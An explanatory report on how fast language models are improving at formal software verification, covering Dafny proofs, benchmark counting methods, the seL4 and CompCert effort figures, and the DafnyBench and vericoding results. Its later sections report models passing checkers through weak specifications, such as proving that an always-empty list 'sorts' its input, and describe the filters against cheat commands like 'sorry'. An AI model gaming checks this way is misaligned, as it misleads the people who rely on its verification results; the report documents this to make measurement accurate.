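# How fast AI is improving at formal software verification, and whether the trend will continue

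## What a formal proof of software establishes and how success is counted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. Someone writes the proof, and a computer checks it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Alan Turing in 1950 but adds that it has been applied to only a tiny fraction of software, because it takes far more human labour than programming.

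Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of these proofs. Researchers test them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, and report the share for which the checking tool accepts the result. That share depends on what the model had to write, how demanding the specification was and how many tries the model had.

### A small program and its proof

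The program below finds the largest number in an array, a row of values whose positions are numbered from 0. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
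    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, meaning that whoever calls the program must supply an array with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes. The first is that no element exceeds the result `m`, and the second is that some element equals it. These three lines are the specification, and leaving one out changes what a proof establishes. Without the second postcondition, a program that returned a number larger than everything in the array would pass. The University of Maryland's lecture notes *Verification with Dafny* give a cruder example, a specification for sorting two numbers that requires only that the first output not exceed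 the second. A method that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 and 42 satisfies it.

The `invariant` lines belong to the proof. They are annotations, additions that help the tool find the proof and have no effect when the program runs. Dafny needs them because a loop may run any number of times, and no tool can follow every case separately. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The online textbook of LEAP at Chapman lists three requirements for an invariant, which work out as follows here:

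- It must hold at the start. Before the first pass `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements.
- Each pass must preserve it. Suppose `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. The pass replaces `m` with `a[i]` if `a[i]` is greater, so `m` becomes the largest of the first `i + 1`, and then `i` goes up by one.
- Once the loop has ended, it must imply the postcondition. The loop ends when `i` is no longer below the length of the array, and the first invariant keeps `i` from exceeding that length. So `i` equals the length, and the first `i` elements are the whole array.

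Dafny turns these claims into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. If Z3 proves them all, Dafny accepts the program. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which it can do without help here because the distance between `i` and the length shrinks with every pass.

Most incomplete versions of the program fail verification. The University of Maryland notes build a similar program, for the smallest element, line by line. With no precondition, Dafny reports that `a[0]` may not exist. With the full specification but no invariants, it cannot prove the postconditions, although the code is correct. If the programmer adds the invariants about the first `i` elements but not the one that limits `i`, Dafny reports that `a[k]` may lie outside the array. The limit `i < a.Length` also fails, because the last pass raises `i` to `a.Length`. If the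 programmer makes a real mistake, such as writing `<` for `>` in the comparison, Dafny reports that the loop does not preserve the invariant.

A rejection can therefore mean either that the code and the specification disagree, or that they agree but the solver could not find the proof, as the official Dafny guide explains. Benchmarks do not distinguish the two. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, counts a correct program as a failure if it lacks, for example, a loop invariant. A low score on such a benchmark is mostly evidence of difficulty with proofs. Bursuc and colleagues likewise found that models produced implementations easily but struggled with the proofs.

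### Proof, testing and the trusted base

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs are correct. For `Largest`, a tester might try an array in ascending order, one in descending order and one with a single element. The proof covers every array of every length. The tests cover almost none of these, because even an array of three 32-bit numbers has 2^96 possible contents, about 8 followed by 28 zeros.

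A formal proof of a program holds only for the machine that the proof describes. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports a bug that remained for two decades in a binary search, a standard method for finding a value in a sorted array, although Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. The program found the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. Bentley's proof was sound for ideal integers, which have no upper limit. With 32-bit integers, however, the sum can exceed the largest value they hold if the array has about a billion elements or more, and it then wraps round to a negative number. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

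Dafny's `int` is also an ideal integer, so a Dafny proof of the same line would go through. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, uses Rust's fixed-size integers, so the programmer must also prove that the sum never overflows. Bursuc and colleagues say this extra work is probably one reason models score lower in Verus than in Dafny.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the specification, the checking tool, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the assumptions about the hardware. According to the essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), if a proof assistant checks the proof and a compiler that is itself proved correct translates the program, the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The user also has to trust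 the processor. It does not matter who or what wrote the proof, so language models can be used to write proofs even though they make mistakes. Specifications sometimes contain mistakes and checkers sometimes have flaws, and a pass rate does not reveal them.

### Two families of tools

Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers, which means that the user adds annotations to the program and an automatic solver looks for the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) also puts F\*, a language that researchers have used to verify cryptographic code, in this group. The other group is proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle. In a proof assistant, a person or another program has to supply the steps of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

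*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a study that translated mathematical problems into Dafny, distinguishes Dafny from Lean and Rocq by what counts as a proof. In Lean or Rocq, the proof is an explicit object that the user builds with commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces a goal, which is a statement still to be proved, with simpler goals or none, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Dafny has no such object, so the user writes annotations that guide the solver's search, and the solver does the arithmetic and routine logic that tactics would have to spell out.

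Zhao and colleagues show the same small function in Dafny, Lean and Verus. It searches a sorted list for the first value at or above a target. At one point the proof needs the fact that every value from the current position onward is also at or above the target. In the Dafny version, a single line asserts this and the solver proves it. The Lean version writes out the proof, which takes an arbitrary position in that range and considers two cases. If it is the current position, the fact is already available. If it is further along, the order of the list gives one inequality, and a library lemma chains it to another. The Verus version also uses the solver but needs more text than Dafny here, including conversions from Rust's machine integers to mathematical ones.

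*Leroy and Blazy were right* (2022) redoes a larger Coq proof in the auto-active verifier Why3. The proof is about a memory model, a formal account of how programs read and write memory. In Why3, 115 proof obligations replaced about 870 lines of Coq script, nearly 90% of the original. The interactive parts needed 46.8% fewer steps than in Coq. However, the original proof was old, and the paper acknowledges that experts could shorten it considerably with the automation Coq has since gained.

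Proofs in Lean or Rocq take more writing, but they depend on a smaller trusted base. Zhao and colleagues point out that a Dafny proof relies on Z3, a very large program with a known history of bugs, while a Lean proof relies on a small kernel. Lean also shows the exact goal that remains open when a proof fails, whereas a solver often gives little indication of why it failed. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing Lean for AI-written proofs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from reported problems in real software, provides some support for that reasoning. Models there ran Lean about 1.7 times for each successful check, compared with about 2.6 times for Nagini, an auto-active verifier for Python.

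The families overlap. Isabelle has a strong automatic component called Sledgehammer, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes. Conversely, *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (2025) describes a prototype for writing proofs step by step in Dafny.

### What the model has to write

Benchmarks that all carry the label "verification" set at least four different tasks.

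- Annotating finished code. The model receives a program and its specification and adds invariants, assertions and lemmas (auxiliary statements that need proofs of their own) until the verifier accepts the whole. DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, tests this.
- Proving a stated lemma. The model receives a precise statement, usually from an existing project in a proof assistant, and writes the proof. CoqStoq, a benchmark in Coq, is of this kind.
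- Vericoding. The model receives a specification and writes both the program and the proof. The word comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who formed it as a contrast to "vibe coding", the generation of programs from loose descriptions in ordinary language.
- Writing the specification. The model receives documentation or a request in ordinary language and states formally what the program must do. The Lean benchmarks CLEVER and VERINA include this step alongside the writing of code and proof.

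The tasks are not equally hard. Vericoding requires a model to write more than annotation does, but it also lets the model choose a program that is easy to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues allow this on purpose, and their models could change the program between tries. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a problem when the result departs from the request, for instance when a model leaves out the optimisation that makes an algorithm fast. Their specifications could not rule that out, so they use a second language model to compare each accepted program with the algorithm named in the problem.

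Specification writing differs more fundamentally from the other tasks because a verifier can confirm that a program meets a specification, but not that the specification matches what the person wanted. *SWE-Proof* therefore reports it as a separate setting. Models in that paper ran the verifier about 3.3 times per problem when they were given the specification, and 5.1 to 6.1 times when they only had to write one.

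### How one set of runs gives several headline figures

A pass rate is the share of benchmark problems for which the checker accepts the result within the allowed attempts. It depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. In the following invented example, two models each make three independent attempts at ten problems.

| Problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, pass |
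| 2 | pass, pass, fail | pass, fail, pass |
| 3 | pass, fail, pass | fail, pass, fail |
| 4 | pass, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| 5 | fail, pass, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| 6 | fail, fail, pass | fail, fail, fail |
| 7 | fail, fail, fail | pass, pass, fail |
| 8 | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, pass |
| 9 | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| 10 | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |

An honest author could report any of these figures from the table:

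| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Model A, average over all single attempts | 10 of 30, or 33% |
| Model A, first attempt only | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Model A, at least one success in three attempts | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Either model, at least one success in three attempts | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| The same, after removing problems 9 and 10 as faulty | 8 of 8, or 100% |

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n independent attempts at a problem and c of them passed, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Averaged over the ten problems, Model A has a pass@1 of 33%, a pass@2 of 50% and a pass@3 of 60%. Pass@k rises quickly with k on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance, at least one of ten independent attempts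 succeeds 89% of the time.

Published pass rates also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The open model GPT-OSS-120B got 21% of the *AlgoVeri* problems past the Dafny verifier in one run with fifteen rounds of correction, and 44% in ten such runs. In each round of correction, the model reads the error messages from the previous round and revises its answer, so the rounds are not independent attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny pass rate over the fifteen rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after the first few and did about as well with the same number of independent attempts.

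The 80% in the table is a model union, a pass rate that counts a problem as solved if any one of several models solved it. Bursuc and colleagues report a headline union of 82% for nine models on vericoding in Dafny; the best single model reached 67.5%. Each model had five tries at most problems, so a problem in the union could have had 45. Their DafnyBench union includes models that did not run on all 782 programs (GLM-4.5 attempted only 278), so more runs could have raised the figure but not lowered it. A union shows what the models of a given date can do between them, but it is a poor guide to what a user with one model will get. Comparing one year's best model with the next year's union overstates the progress.

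Authors also differ in which answers they disqualify. Every tool has some command for accepting a claim without proof, such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny, and a count that includes answers using such commands is worthless. Stricter authors also reject answers that exploit a weak specification. If the passing answer to problem 4 in the invented table had done so, a strict author would report a union of 70% instead of 80%. In *AlgoVeri*, the second model's review lowers Gemini-3 Flash's Dafny result from 56% to 40%.

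The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and sets its number of attempts and its budget. Many recent systems are agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop. In this case they write a proof, read the checker's errors and revise. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for Coq. The agent writes a proof, and the harness has Coq's kernel check it. If the kernel rejects the proof, the harness returns the failing step and the open goal, and the agent may try again up to thirty times. The harness also stops proofs that don't terminate and rejects those from which the agent has silently dropped a lemma.

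The harness can matter as much as the model. *AIProver* (2026), which translates research mathematics into Lean, ran one model under two harnesses with four attempts per problem. Lean accepted output as well-formed for 57.6% of problems under the plain harness and 84.4% under one that its developers had tuned for that model. These results are for mathematical texts, and the gap may not be similar for software. *Turing Agent* (2026), also from mathematics, keeps the model fixed and varies the harness, which makes it easier to tell where an improvement comes from.

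*Turing Agent* also reports pass@1, but defines it as one final submission per problem. This limit is much looser than a single try, since an agent may check and revise its work many times before it submits. *SWE-Proof* allows 250 steps per problem. Money and computing time vary even more than step counts, and authors often leave them unequal. For example, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Codex eight rounds of correction and Gemini-3 Flash fifteen. *Goedel-Code-Prover* reports a 22.0-point difference between its own result in Lean and a Dafny result on the same algorithms, but warns that the two did not use matched amounts of computation.

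## Before 2024, proofs written by hand and the first learned provers

Before language models began doing much of the work, people wrote the proofs of large verified programs by hand. The seL4 microkernel and CompCert C compiler projects published detailed figures for size and effort, and later authors often measure progress against them. Secondhand accounts tend to misstate these figures, so the projects' own papers are more reliable.

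### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel designed to be as small as possible. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) built one called seL4, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and proved in Isabelle that the C code meets its specification.

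The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines states what each request to the kernel must do, but not how. An executable specification of 13,000 lines, which a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third description is the C code itself. The team proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable specification can do. The kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be subverted by a malformed request, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified.

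*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) lists the effort for the first proof, finished in July 2009, separately from the effort for later extensions.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| First proof: general tools and libraries | 9 |
| First proof: writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| First proof: abstract to executable specification | 8 |
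| First proof: executable specification to C | 3 |
| Extension: a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |
| Extension: integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Extension: from the C code to the compiled binary | 2 |
| Extension: a model of how access rights are distributed | 2 |

The first proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself. The team did the work in about four calendar years, so a figure of "twenty years" for seL4 refers to person-years. The extensions bring the total for proofs to about 29 person-years. Most of the extension figures come from a weekly count of each contributor's work, but the figures for the first proof are rough estimates.

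*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) points out that the usual figure of 200,000 lines of proof includes proofs that a program generated, and that people wrote 165,000 lines. Even the seL4 group's own statistics page wrongly lists all 200,000 as manually written. By 2017 the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines. According to the seL4 project, they now extend to the binary code on ARM and RISC-V processors.

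The kernel and its first proof cost $362 per line of code. A standard estimating tool gave 4 person-years for a conventional kernel of the same size. The team expected a second kernel, built with the tools from the first, to need only 8 person-years including its proof. In 2017 they described verification as about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, remembers a higher multiple. In an interview with Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he says that when he worked at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was only worth doing in critical areas such as cryptography. He is estimating from memory and names no project, but the ratio for seL4 is similar, at about nine to one, with 20.5 person-years spent on the proof and 2.2 on the kernel.

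Changes to the kernel required further proof work. Klein and colleagues added a request that combines several existing ones, which took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change introduced single-use permissions to reply to a message. It touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke conditions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

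### CompCert

The compiler belongs to the trusted base of any proof about source code, unless the compiler has a proof of its own. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC processors. He wrote most of it in Coq and proved the following theorem there, for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B:

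If Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong, then C ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepts the source program S and produces the compiled program C. S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B, which includes the program's input and output and whether it ends. Wrong is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. Under the theorem, C behaves as S does, provided that S does nothing undefined. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so testing is still needed to show that CompCert is useful.

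The CompCert development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler makes up 14% of the lines (about 5,900), the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76% (about 32,000). The proof does not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. CompCert later grew, and *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years.

CompCert needed far fewer person-years than seL4, probably in part because a compiler divides naturally into stages. CompCert has 14, and Leroy could prove each one separately and join the results. The usual method for assigning variables to processor registers is hard to prove correct, so he saved much of the work on that stage by leaving the method unverified and proving a small checker that inspects its output every time. Proof assistants similarly check proofs written by language models, so the models themselves don't need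 to be verified. By 2026, an AI agent could write a 7,800-line proof for one stage of another compiler in about four days, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

### What makes a proof expensive

The seL4 team kept every version of its code and proofs, which let researchers study what predicts the effort of verification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results. The size of the executable specification grew in proportion to the size of the C code, with a correlation of 0.95 across the kernel's functions. Effort also grew in proportion to proof length, which explained about 91% of the variation in effort between parts of the project.

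The length of a proof did not grow in proportion to what it proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software proofs in Isabelle. They measured a statement by the number of different definitions it involves. If s is that number and p is the number of lines in the proof, the relationship is roughly

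p ≈ a · s²

where a is a constant that varies widely between projects. A statement twice as large needs about four times as many lines and, since effort follows length, about four times the work.

The fit is close, but it has a weakness as a forecasting tool. In most of the projects, it is much weaker without first removing from each statement the definitions its proof never uses, and nobody can be sure which those are until the proof exists. The team argues that an expert could guess most of them. The pattern is also not general. A check of about 200 articles in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs, found a good fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among the best fits.

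*Benchmarking Crimes* applies the square relationship to whole systems, with verification effort growing as S², where S is the size of the system's specification. This goes further than the data, because the 2017 paper says the link between the size of single statements and the size of a specification still has to be shown. If effort does grow as S², dividing a system into k independent modules of equal size reduces it from S² to k · (S/k)², which is S²/k. Ten modules would take a tenth as much effort as one undivided system. In practice the saving is smaller, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and someone has to prove that the modules work together. In seL4 almost everything depends on everything else, so its team could not divide it this way.

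The post mainly criticizes a popular measure of progress, the number of lines of proof per line of code. This ratio depends heavily on how much the specification demands, so its fall from 19 for seL4 to about 5 for Ironclad, a later system verified in Dafny, does not by itself show a fourfold improvement. For the program `Largest`, proving only that no element exceeds the result would take less proof than also proving that the result is in the array. The code is the same, so the weaker specification lowers the ratio without any improvement in proving. The post estimates, from very few systems, that automatic solvers may reduce the proof for a given specification by a factor of about five, but says they can handle only specifications of limited complexity. In April 2025 its author did not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 at much lower cost any time soon.

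Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) discuss the limits of counting lines of proof. One obvious limit is that a shorter proof may be better.

### The first learned provers

Tools called hammers, such as Isabelle's Sledgehammer, already found some proofs automatically by picking known facts from the library and trying to combine them. Researchers then began to train neural networks on existing proofs. Most of these systems built a proof one step at a time. The network received the current goal and the available assumptions and proposed several next steps. The proof assistant tried them and returned the new goals, and a search procedure decided which to pursue. A single theorem could therefore need many calls to the network.

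*Thor* (2022) combined such a network with a hammer, because language models were poor at choosing the right facts from a library and hammers were good at it. Its developers ran the hammer on the steps of existing proofs and, where it succeeded, replaced the step in the training data with a special marker. The model could then learn to produce the marker where the hammer was likely to succeed. Whenever it produced the marker in a new proof, Thor ran the hammer.

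*Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) did without the search and generated a whole proof from the statement of a theorem. It used Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, after further training on Isabelle proofs. The model typically generated 16 or 64 candidate proofs for each theorem, and the theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of them.

One of their examples is about a function f for which f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The theorem is that applying f to a sum over a set gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding up. The human proof has 17 lines. It treats finite and infinite sets separately and, for finite sets, proceeds by induction, adding one element at a time. Baldur found a proof of two lines:

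```
by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)
   (simp_all add: assms)
```

The rule named in the first line covers both kinds of set, and the second line has Isabelle simplify what remains. Sledgehammer cannot prove this theorem by default because the proof requires induction.

Another of Baldur's attempts at the same theorem failed because it started the induction without dealing with infinite sets. Isabelle rejected it with an error message saying that it could not determine which induction rule to use. First and colleagues trained a second model to repair such failures by generating a new proof from the theorem, the failed proof and the error message. To make the training examples, they ran the first model on theorems with known human proofs, collected its failures and used the human proofs as the correct answers. Repair raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with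 using the same computation for new attempts, and the error message was essential to the gain.

First and colleagues report these results on 6,336 theorems:

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Earlier step-by-step search with a smaller model | 39.0% |
| Baldur, whole proofs without repair | 47.9% |
| Thor | 57.0% |
| Ten Baldur models, any one succeeding | 58.0% |
| Thor and Baldur, either one succeeding | 65.7% |

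Between them, Baldur and Thor proved 65.7% of the theorems. Baldur proved fewer than Thor, but it proved about a fifth of the theorems that Thor failed to prove.

### Why projects did not become cheaper

These percentages are shares of theorems that people had already stated and proved, after writing the definitions and lemmas leading up to them. A Baldur model that could read the preceding lines of the file proved 47.5% of the theorems, compared with 40.7% for a model of the same size that couldn't.

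In a new project, people first have to work out what to prove. In seL4's proof from the abstract to the executable specification, 80% of the effort went into invariants, conditions that must hold throughout the kernel. There were more than 150 invariants, many of them complex. The work also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs. A prover that only looks for proofs of given statements does not find invariants or correct specifications.

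The percentages also give every theorem the same weight, although some take far more work to prove than others. Suppose a project has 66 theorems with 5-line proofs and 34 with 100-line proofs. A prover that solves all the short ones and none of the long ones scores 66%, but it has written only 330 of the 3,730 lines, or 9%. The square relationship makes such an imbalance likely in software. Baldur could also write only short proofs, because the theorem, any context and the proof had to fit into 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

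A program's proof is complete only when every lemma in it is proved. If Thor and Baldur together had proved 65.7% of the 15,018 lemmas that Matichuk and colleagues studied, people would still have had to prove more than 5,000, probably including most of the difficult ones.

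## From 2024 to September 2025, the first measured trend in three languages

Thor and Baldur were specialised systems for proofs in Isabelle. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose language models by giving them whole Dafny programs to annotate. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with the same programs, prompts and number of attempts. The two sets of results give a trend for one task in one language. Bursuc and colleagues also tested vericoding in Dafny, Verus and Lean, but only once, so those results show how the languages compared in 2025, not how fast AI was improving in each.

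### DafnyBench in June 2024

DafnyBench contains 782 programs with about 53,000 lines of code. Most of them, 556, come from GitHub. Loughridge and colleagues downloaded about 15,000 Dafny files from before the end of 2023 and removed near-copies, which left about 5,000. They then discarded files that Dafny could not verify, files without postconditions and files without assertions or invariants. Another 62 are textbook examples from an earlier benchmark, Clover, and 164 are simple Python problems that GPT-4 had translated into Dafny for the dafny-synthesis benchmark. The average program has about 1,900 characters and two methods, and the longest has 28,736 characters.

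Each test problem was a program with every assertion and loop invariant deleted and the gaps left unmarked. For the program `Largest`, the model would have received everything except the three `invariant` lines. The model had to return the whole program with working annotations. An answer passed if Dafny verified it, the preconditions and postconditions were unchanged, and the model had not switched verification off or assumed something false.

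Each model had up to ten attempts per program. After a failed attempt it received Dafny's error message and tried again.

| Model | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| No model | 26.9% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |

The first row shows how often Dafny's solver verified a program without annotations. If Claude 3 Opus also passed all of those programs, it solved about 56% of the ones that needed annotations. CodeLlama-7b solved almost none of them. Loughridge and colleagues report that it sometimes copied or slightly changed a program that already verified, but could not add annotations where Dafny needed them.

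The best models passed about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and about 65% by the fifth, then gained very little. Some flattening is expected, because the programs that remain after several attempts are the harder ones. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that the models used the error messages poorly or that the task was too hard for them. The researchers did not run ten independent attempts for comparison, so the results do not show how much the messages helped.

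Success also fell as programs became longer and as more annotation was deleted. A longer program has more to verify and more dependencies between its parts. The limit on output length may also have lowered success on the longest programs, because the models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer and a program of 28,736 characters would almost certainly not fit.

### The same programs in September 2025

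Bursuc and colleagues ran seven newer models on DafnyBench. They used a random sample of programs for the models that did not finish the whole set.

| Model | Programs attempted | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 782 | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 782 | 85.2% |
| Grok Code | 782 | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 278 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 437 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 621 | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 768 | 72.0% |
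| Any of the seven | 782 | 96.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96%, but this compares a single model, Claude 3 Opus, with the model union, as the body of the paper states. For single models, the rise is from 67.8% to 89.2%. Nobody reported a union for the five models of 2024, so the unions can't be compared.

The difference between 89.2% and 96.8% matters more than its size suggests. Claude 3 Opus left about 252 programs unverified. Claude Opus 4.1 left about 84, a third as many, and the seven models together left about 25, a tenth as many as Claude 3 Opus. A growth rate fitted to the headline figures would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast the best model improved.

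The conditions were close to those of 2024 but slightly more generous. Bursuc and colleagues kept the original prompts and the ten attempts with error messages. They doubled the limit on answer length to about 8,200 tokens, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning, and set a time limit of 120 seconds. A model that reached the length limit could repeat that attempt up to three times. Most programs are short enough that the old limit would not have mattered much to Claude 3 Opus, so the higher limit is unlikely to explain much of the 21-point rise. GPT-5 still reached the new limit, which Bursuc and colleagues give as the reason for its low score.

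A more serious problem is that the newer models may have seen the answers in training. Loughridge and colleagues warned that models might have trained on the GitHub files, and by 2025 the benchmark had also been public for more than a year. Neither paper measures how much this raised the scores, so the 21-point gain may overstate the improvement in ability.

By September 2025 DafnyBench was close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to separate them, but harder tasks built from the same programs were not. Bursuc and colleagues split the DafnyBench files into 443 vericoding tasks, each with one main method, and deleted the code and helper lemmas as well as the annotations. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of these with five attempts, and 71.9% were solved by at least one of nine models, although the original programs were just as public. The 96% therefore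 applies to annotating finished code and is a poor guide to how often models could write a verified program.

### How Bursuc and colleagues built the vericoding benchmark

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. About half, 6,174, are new or newly translated. They come from three kinds of material:

- Existing verification benchmarks. DafnyBench supplied tasks in Dafny, Verified Cogen from the software company JetBrains supplied tasks in Verus, and VERINA and CLEVER supplied tasks in Lean.
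- Collections of ordinary programming problems. APPS and HumanEval contain problems for Python programmers. FVAPPS consists of APPS problems with Lean specifications added.
- Documentation of mathematical software. Most of these tasks describe functions in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. A further set, BigNum, covers arithmetic on very large numbers of the kind used in cryptography.

Bursuc and colleagues removed any existing solutions and used language models to translate most of the specifications into the other languages. The translating model corrected its translations using the errors the checker reported. The researchers then used a language model to assess whether each translation kept the original conditions, and inspected a random sample by hand.

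Bursuc and colleagues had 10,868 specifications left after removing those that did not compile or failed the quality checks. They reported the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks separately because those specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. The headline rates cover 6,861 tasks: 2,334 in Dafny, 2,166 in Verus and 2,361 in Lean. Many of these tasks are similar to one another. In Dafny, 42% of the tasks from DafnyBench and 51% of those from Verified Cogen are near-duplicates. Nearly all the BigNum tasks are near-duplicates by design, because the researchers made 62 tasks from 13 functions by varying which helper functions they supplied.

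One BigNum task is to add two numbers written in binary. The specification includes a function that converts a list of bits into a number, with the lowest bit first, so the list 0, 1, 1 stands for 6. The precondition is that both input lists contain only zeros and ones. The postconditions are that the output list contains only zeros and ones and its value is the sum of the two input values. The model has to write the addition, including carrying, and prove that it works for lists of any length. In the Dafny version, the conversion is a ghost function, which exists only for the specification, so the program cannot call it to compute the answer.

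### Attempts, prompts and cheating

A model received a file with gaps and returned text for each gap. If its answer failed, the model received the error messages and could revise, with up to five attempts per task, or ten for BigNum. All the attempts took place in a single conversation. Bursuc and colleagues did not try restarting a model from scratch, and they note that a model might have got stuck in a bad approach.

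Each language had two prompts, one for the first answer and one for repairs. The Dafny and Verus prompts included samples of the language's syntax. The Lean prompt did not, but it allowed the model to leave `sorry` in early attempts as long as the final answer had none. Bursuc and colleagues tried some variations informally but did not fully optimise the prompts or train the models further. In a workshop talk in January 2026, they called these "straightforward LLM-prompting experiments". The rates are therefore closer to a lower bound on what the models of that date could do than to their best possible performance.

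An answer had to pass both the proof checker and a script that rejected commands used to cheat, such as `sorry` and `assume(false)`. The model also could not edit the specification, so it could not replace a demanding postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues also worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, making the checker ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

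These filters do not catch a correct proof of a specification that is too weak. One CLEVER task asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification requires that the output is in order and that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model wrote a function that always returns the empty list and proved that it meets this specification. No number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the "exactly when" condition are always false, which satisfies it.

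Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. All the answers were valid proofs, but roughly a quarter solved a different task from the one intended. The sample is too small to correct the success rate for any one language.

### Results for each model

All three headline rates, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, are unions of nine models.

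| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
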